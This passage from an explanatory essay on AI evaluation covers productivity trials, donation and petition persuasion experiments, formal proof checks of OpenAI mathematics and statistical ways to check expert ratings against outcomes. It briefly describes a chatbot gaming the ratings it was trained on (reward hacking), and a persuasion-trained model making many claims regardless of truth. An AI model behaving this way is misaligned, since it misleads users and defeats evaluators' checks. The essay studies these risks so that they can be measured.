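Skilled programmers can be much worse at judging how AI affects their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

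| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 71 minutes |

The measured result came from the developers' own records of how long each task took. They could report the time for one task reasonably well and still be wrong about the effect of AI, because they did each task only once. Seeing the effect required comparing the average times for tasks done with and without AI.

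The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. As with the automated depression raters, estimates can rank cases well and still be consistently too low. Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to improve their own estimate. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers had expected those tasks to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%.

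Recordings of the developers' screens suggest that, with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, which may have made it seem to take less time, but the study did not test this.

The result comes from 16 people working on large projects they knew very well. They needed less help there, and the model lacked much of their background knowledge. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the same slowdown in new projects or unfamiliar code.

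### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported results in February for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had been in the first study took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%, which is smaller than the 19% slowdown in the first study.

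METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 15% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

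METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on something else, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken.

METR thinks AI probably saved these developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimates are probably too low. This is plausible, since the tools had improved and both estimates moved in that direction. But the argument that the estimates are too low depends partly on developers' beliefs about which tasks AI would speed up, and developers in the first study badly misjudged how much AI helped them. They may still know which tasks AI helps with most, even if they overestimate how much it helps.

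From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data that would not have been worth building by hand. Respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly. Asking about value avoids the problem of tasks that people would not otherwise do, but respondents still have to imagine their work without AI.

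### Defects and effects

The maintainers and the developers had similar expertise but faced different questions. A maintainer could point to the lines in a solution that broke other code. Similarly, the engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could point to a function name that the tests required but the description left out, and GPT-4o's testers could observe its manner in their own conversations. A developer estimating how much time AI had saved had to compare a finished task with a version of the same task that never happened. A psychiatrist who rates how likely a reply is to cause harm also has to judge something they can't observe, because the harm would happen later, to someone they never meet.

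Experts can estimate some things they can't yet see. The developers predicted the length of tasks fairly well, probably because they have seen for years how long each one takes. They never find out how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, so ordinary experience doesn't correct their beliefs about AI. Reviewers of research proposals had a similar difficulty until someone carried out the ideas.

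The distinction is not sharp. Deciding whether to merge code partly means predicting how hard it will be to maintain, which may be one reason the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human solutions. Experts can also overlook a defect in the material they are reviewing, as the first reviewers of SWE-bench Verified did.

Even when experts notice a defect, they may not know how much it matters. GPT-4o's testers noticed that its manner had changed, but they couldn't tell from their own conversations how many people the change would hurt. A maintainer can see that a solution is too long, but would have to merge it and track later repairs to learn whether it creates more work for the project than it saves.

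## Evaluation designs that check ratings against outcomes

Tracking later repairs would test the maintainers' judgement. Evaluators can check most expert ratings in a similar way, but the methods differ greatly in cost and in how much they prove.

### Randomised trials with a measured outcome

In a randomised trial, evaluators randomly assign people to two groups, one that uses a new model and one that uses the old model or none. They then measure people's outcomes, such as whether they recover. If experts also rate the outputs without knowing which model wrote them, the evaluators can see whether the better-rated model also led to better outcomes.

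In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a trial that measured persuasion by how much money participants donated. Each participant had a text conversation, usually lasting about ten minutes. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about giving to Save the Children. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, recruited from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. Afterwards, each could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

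The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms they were asked about, so in this case the ratings agreed with the difference in donations.

The trial was fairly cheap because its outcome was immediate and common. The bonuses for all 2,888 participants cost less than £3,000, although the canvassers earned £140 an hour. A trial with a rare outcome can need more than 100,000 people, as it would have at the Kenyan clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied.

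A trial can also measure the wrong outcome. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and again asked them to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The first day's figures would have misled a charity looking for regular donors. Donations from a small bonus in a paid study may also be a poor predictor of larger gifts.

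### Carrying out proposals, including the weak ones

Evaluators can collect ratings of research ideas, treatment plans or lesson plans, then have other people carry out the proposals and measure the results. This shows whether the ratings predict which proposals work. Carrying out the proposals takes a lot of time, roughly 100 hours per idea in the Stanford study of research ideas.

Which proposals are carried out matters as much as how many. A funder who carries out only the top-rated tenth will never find out whether the rest would have done as well. The funder should instead choose at random within each band of ratings, so that some poorly rated proposals are carried out too. This is hard to defend to a donor, but there is no other way to learn whether the ratings are worth paying for.

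A good idea can fail because the person who tried it was careless. Giving each idea to two teams would show how much of the result depends on the team, but it would double the work. Evaluators should also decide in advance which measured result they will compare the ratings with, because otherwise they end up comparing one set of opinions with another.

### Rating cases whose outcomes are already on record

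When outcomes are already on record, evaluators can have experts or automated graders rate old consultation notes or lesson transcripts without seeing the outcomes, then compare the ratings with the records. Hardy and Kim did this with pupils' test results. This design takes weeks instead of years and puts nobody at risk.

They also recommend comparing ratings with a baseline. A correlation as low as 0.1 between ratings and pupils' learning might be respectable if a teacher's years of experience or last year's results predict learning no better. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a low correlation reflects poor ratings or an outcome that is hard to predict.

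Records can mislead because nobody assigned the cases at random. Suppose that doctors write fuller notes for sicker patients, and experts rate fuller notes more highly. Sicker patients will do worse, so good ratings will appear to predict bad outcomes. Statisticians can adjust for how ill each patient was, but only as far as the records describe it. Old records also mostly describe human work, and raters who judge doctors' notes well may be worse at judging a model's, which can be fluent and wrong in unfamiliar ways.

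### Inserted errors

Evaluators can also measure how much raters miss by planting errors in model outputs and counting how many the raters catch. Farrow and colleagues did this to test medical rubrics, and the same method works for human raters.

Suppose evaluators insert one dangerous error into each of 40 replies and mix them with 160 unaltered ones. The raters catch 30 of the 40, or 75% (95% interval about 60% to 86%). They also find 60 genuine errors that nobody planted. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 60/0.75 = 80 of them, and the raters missed about 20. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, the number of genuine errors could be anywhere from about 70 to 100.

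This takes a few days and needs no patients. It also reveals errors that all the raters miss, which agreement statistics can't do.

The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If a language model inserted them, they may be cruder than the mistakes that models make by accident, which would make the catch rate too high. Raters who know that one reply in five contains an error will probably read more carefully than usual. Planted errors also can't include kinds that nobody has thought of. A high catch rate doesn't show how much harm each error would do, so it can support claims about raters' attention but not about patient outcomes.

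### Formal and physical checks

Some claims can be checked without raters. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that every step follows from the ones before, and rejects a faulty proof even if it is elegant.

OpenAI has published mathematics with and without formal verification. It formalised all ten proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), and Quartz (2026) reports that the code left no step unproved. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

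OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. These numbers are not an error rate, because people can find errors only in manuscripts they have read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

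Mathematicians have to rely on expert judgement for results without formal proofs. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

A formal check can be sound and still check the wrong thing. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a different solution. Somebody therefore still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the claim people care about, and Lean can't judge whether a theorem is interesting either.

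The computation required is modest compared with an expert's time. Mint reports that formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes solution took 17 hours, after 88 hours spent finding it. The greater limitation is that few safety questions have a formal answer. For example, no program can prove that a reply will comfort a frightened person. In a laboratory, the closest equivalent to a formal proof is a physical test, such as whether cells survived in the trial with novices.

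Evaluators could also use formal proofs to test the experts. They could ask mathematicians to judge a batch of unformalised proofs, then try to formalise each one and count the faulty proofs that the mathematicians had passed. A failed attempt to formalise a proof does not by itself show that the proof is faulty, since the translator may be at fault.

### Follow-up after release

The last design is to track what happens to people after they use the system. A developer records which version produced each output, asks a random sample of users for permission to contact them, and checks on them weeks or months later. This can reveal harms that no rubric covered, including among people who would never volunteer for a study. But it detects harms only after they have happened, and following up with people who discussed suicide with a chatbot raises serious privacy concerns.

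OpenAI's mathematics release had part of such a system. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions procedures for revising papers, and the company promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Anyone can therefore count the corrections, but it is less clear who is finding the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's November account credits outside experts. A developer that wants to know how well its own review works should record who found the error behind each correction.

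The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the thousands it didn't solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell how often the model produces a convincing proof of something false.

Follow-up studies usually have no comparison group. If 5% of a chatbot's distressed users are worse a month later, the figure without the chatbot might have been 8% or 3%. An A/B test would solve this if it measured how users fared and not only which version they liked. Missing answers are harder to deal with because the people doing worst may be the least likely to reply.

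### When a proxy may replace an outcome

Evaluators can't run a trial for every model version, so they want to know when they can rely on a rating alone. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

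In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding whether a proxy can stand in for an outcome. Applied to expert ratings of a new chatbot version, they would be:

1. The new version changes the ratings.
2. The new version changes the outcome.
3. Ratings are related to the outcome.
4. Among people whose replies got the same rating, the version makes no further difference to the outcome.

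The fourth is the demanding one. In symbols, P(outcome | rating, version) = P(outcome | rating). An invented trial with 1,000 people in each group shows how a rating can fail it:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Reply rated good | 300 of 500 recover (60%) | 440 of 800 recover (55%) |
| Reply rated poor | 200 of 500 recover (40%) | 70 of 200 recover (35%) |
| All | 500 of 1,000 recover (50%) | 510 of 1,000 recover (51%) |

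The share of replies rated good rises from 50% with the old version to 80% with the new one, and with both versions, people whose replies were rated good are more likely to recover. With the old version, 60% of them recover, compared with 40% of the others. If the ratings captured everything that mattered, overall recovery would rise from 50% to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. It rises only to 51%, because the recovery rate at each rating is 5 percentage points lower with the new version. Perhaps the new version had learned to sound caring in ways that impressed the raters but didn't help the users.

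But the table could also be explained by the old version earning good ratings only in easy conversations, and the new one earning them in hard conversations as well. Among people whose replies were rated well, those who used the new version would then have been in worse trouble to begin with. Random assignment made the two groups alike overall, but not within each rating. Prentice's fourth condition can therefore fail when the rating is sound, or hold by luck when it isn't. The condition also looks satisfied in a trial too small to detect a remaining difference. The second condition is a problem too, because a trial can't meet it without finding a clear change in the outcome.

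For these reasons, medical statisticians also look across many trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome. If trials with larger effects on the proxy reliably have larger effects on the outcome, the proxy can help predict the result of the next trial. This test differs from checking whether patients who score better on the proxy have better outcomes within one trial, and a proxy can pass one test and fail the other.

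*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments in which AI models tried to persuade people to support a real petition. The researchers measured how far people's attitudes moved, the usual proxy in persuasion research, and whether they then signed with their name and email address. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

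These correlations are very imprecise. With 15 points, a rough 95% interval for the first runs from −0.48 to 0.55, and with eight points the second runs from −0.60 to 0.79. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any real relation harder to detect. The result for one strategy is more informative than the correlations. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it added the fewest signatures, 16.2 percentage points compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Effects on attitudes would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a strategy for gaining signatures. The researchers suggest that facts persuade people who disagree, while signatures come mostly from people who already agreed and needed prompting.

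To pass the same test, expert ratings would need a series of randomised comparisons between model versions, each measuring both ratings and outcomes. Ten comparisons would be a bare minimum, because even a correlation of 0.8 between the effects on ratings and the effects on outcomes would then have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The rubric and the type of rater would have to stay the same throughout, and the versions would have to differ enough for their outcomes to differ.

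Even if trials showed that ratings predicted outcomes, they would justify only limited reliance on the ratings. Ratings that had worked for ten versions of a chatbot might fail for the eleventh if its developer had trained it on those same ratings, because it could learn to score well without producing better outcomes (reward hacking). Drug companies can't optimize a drug for a blood test in quite the same way. Developers would therefore need to repeat the trials from time to time, and no developer appears to have published even a first series for expert ratings of chatbot replies.

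### Combining many ratings with a few outcomes

A developer with thousands of ratings and money for a few hundred follow-ups doesn't have to choose between them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use both. They wrote about predictions from machine-learning systems, but the arithmetic also works for ratings:

corrected share = F − D

F is the share of all outputs that raters called safe. D is the average amount by which the ratings were too favourable in a random sample with known outcomes. The 95% interval is:

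corrected share ± 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

Here n is the number of outputs with known outcomes, N is the number with ratings, V₁ is the variance of the rating errors and V₂ is the variance of the ratings.

Suppose raters call 96% of 10,000 outputs safe, and the developer then tracks the outcomes of 400 chosen at random. Of these 400, 28 rated safe turn out badly and 8 rated unsafe turn out well.

1. Each of the 28 counts as an error of +1, each of the 8 as −1, and the other 364 as 0.
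2. The average error is (28 − 8)/400 = 0.05, so the corrected share is 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91.
3. The variance of the errors is 36/400 − 0.05² = 0.0875.
4. The variance of the ratings is 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384.
5. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0875/400 + 0.0384/10,000) = 0.029.

The corrected share is therefore 91%, with an interval of about 88% to 94%. Without the follow-up, the developer would have reported 96%, with an interval of 95.6% to 96.4%. That interval is much narrower, but the 96% figure understates the share of bad outcomes by more than half (4% instead of 9%). Rating another 100,000 outputs would narrow the interval further without correcting this error.

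The ratings contributed little to the estimate. If raters had called 384 of the 400 sampled outputs safe, matching the overall 96%, then 364 of the 400 turned out well. That is again 91%, and the 400 outcomes alone give an interval of 88.2% to 93.8%, slightly narrower than the 88.1% to 93.9% from combining outcomes with ratings. Raters had flagged only eight of the 36 outputs that turned out badly, so their ratings correlated with the outcomes at only 0.29.

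In a later version of the method, explained in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), evaluators multiply the ratings by a weight before combining them with the outcomes. The right weight guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from the outcomes alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.41, and the interval narrows to 88.3% to 93.7%. The developer would get about the same interval from 436 outcomes and no ratings, so the 10,000 ratings add about as much precision as 36 more outcomes would.

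More generally, if ratings are plentiful and correlate with outcomes at r, then n outcomes plus the ratings are worth about n/(1 − r²) outcomes alone:

| Correlation of ratings with outcomes | Value of 400 outcomes plus many ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.29 | 437 outcomes |
| 0.50 | 533 outcomes |
| 0.80 | 1,111 outcomes |
| 0.90 | 2,105 outcomes |

This gives evaluators a practical way to judge how useful a rating is. If an expert takes ten minutes to rate a reply and a follow-up call takes an hour, ratings that correlate with outcomes at 0.29 are a poor way to spend money on this question. They may still help with other tasks, such as finding replies to fix.

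The correction depends on the 400 people being a random sample. If they are just those who answered the phone, it applies only to people who answer the phone. The outcomes must also come from the same model and the same kinds of users as the ratings, so last year's correction may not suit this year's model.

### What to report when there are no outcomes

Developers often have only ratings, but they can still publish them in a form that lets others judge how far to trust them.

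An average rating is less informative than the individual scores because it hides disagreement between raters. A reply that three raters score 3, 3 and 3 out of 5 has the same average as one they score 5, 3 and 1, but only the second needs another look. Developers should publish every rater's score for every output, or at least the distribution of scores.

Developers should also report agreement on the dangerous cases separately, since high overall agreement reveals little about them. If three clinicians each judge 1,000 replies, a simple count is enough:

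| Clinicians who call the reply dangerous | Replies |
|---|---|
| None | 960 |
| One | 25 |
| Two | 10 |
| All three | 5 |

Pairs of clinicians agree on 97.7% of the replies on average. But when one clinician calls a reply dangerous, a second agrees only 42% of the time. The 40 replies that worried at least one clinician would be worth publishing in full where privacy allows.

Readers also need to know the raters' specialty, experience, employer and outlook, with outlook preferably recorded before the raters saw any replies. If every psychiatrist on a panel shared psychiatrist C's view of reminders, for instance, they would give low scores for boundaries and agree closely. Names are less important, and some raters will have good reasons to stay anonymous.

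The developer should write down what the ratings are supposed to show, ideally before collecting them. Ratings can directly support the claim that clinicians found fewer breaches of the developer's written rules in version B than in version A, in difficult English-language conversations. To conclude that version B is safer for people in crisis, the developer must also assume that the rules are good, that test conversations resemble real ones, and that users respond as the clinicians expect. Listing those assumptions would show other researchers which one to test first.

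### Objections to measuring outcomes

Outcomes can arrive too late to inform a release, since a company may replace a chatbot long before anyone knows how its users are after six months. This is a strong argument against making every release wait for a trial, but a weaker one against running trials at all, because a trial of an old model can still show whether a panel of experts using its rubric predicted outcomes. Early outcomes, such as whether someone called a crisis line that week, also help, but they are still proxies for later ones. In the donation study, the AI's large advantage on the first day was undetectable months later.

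Outcomes are also noisy. Noise shrinks as a study grows, but a bias that all raters share does not, as the 10,000 ratings in the worked example illustrate. The objection does hold for small studies, because a trial with 50 people in each group will usually detect no effect. It would be foolish to give that result more weight than specific, dangerous errors found by a careful panel.

Outcome measures can be gamed, just as ratings can, once a developer trains on them or uses them to choose between versions of a model. In their experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, though accuracy varied widely between models. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. A developer who trained a model to change minds might therefore get one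 that makes many claims regardless of whether they are true. Evaluators who measure outcomes still need to check how the model achieved them.

The best protection is to keep some outcomes out of training, have an outside group measure them, and include a few that might get worse, such as whether people were misinformed. Even then, a company that releases only versions that pass will slowly select for whatever helps a version pass. Outcomes are still harder to fake than opinions in one respect, because flattery that could sway a rater has no effect on whether a cell culture grows.

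The most serious objection to checking ratings against outcomes is that evaluators cannot ethically wait for a catastrophe, such as an epidemic, to find out whether biologists judged a model correctly. Developers also can't learn much from the absence of disasters. If none of 10,000 conversations leads to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would be intolerable for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

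Evaluators can, however, measure how well people perform harmless versions of the intermediate steps, as the laboratory trial did with novices. An attacker who has to complete every step in a sequence can't be more likely to complete them all than to complete the hardest one. So if only 5% of novices can manage a harmless version of one necessary step, at most 5% of similar novices with similar help could complete the whole sequence, however good the model's advice on the other steps. This limit doesn't apply to experts, or to attackers who can pay to avoid that step, find an easier route or take longer than the participants had.

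Developers can also use intermediate steps to test the experts they rely on. Before each harmless experiment, biologists can forecast its result, and developers can give more weight to the judgement of those who forecast well. A specialist who is repeatedly wrong about how much novices achieve with a model's help should have less say in deciding whether the model is safe to release, though good forecasts about cell culture don't guarantee good ones about weapons.

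Some steps will have no safe version, and for those developers will still depend on expert opinion. How they use it should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. If three out of ten specialists think a model would give real help with a weapon, the average opinion is that it wouldn't. A developer that waits for the average to change before adding safeguards is treating a missed catastrophe as no worse than an unnecessary refusal.
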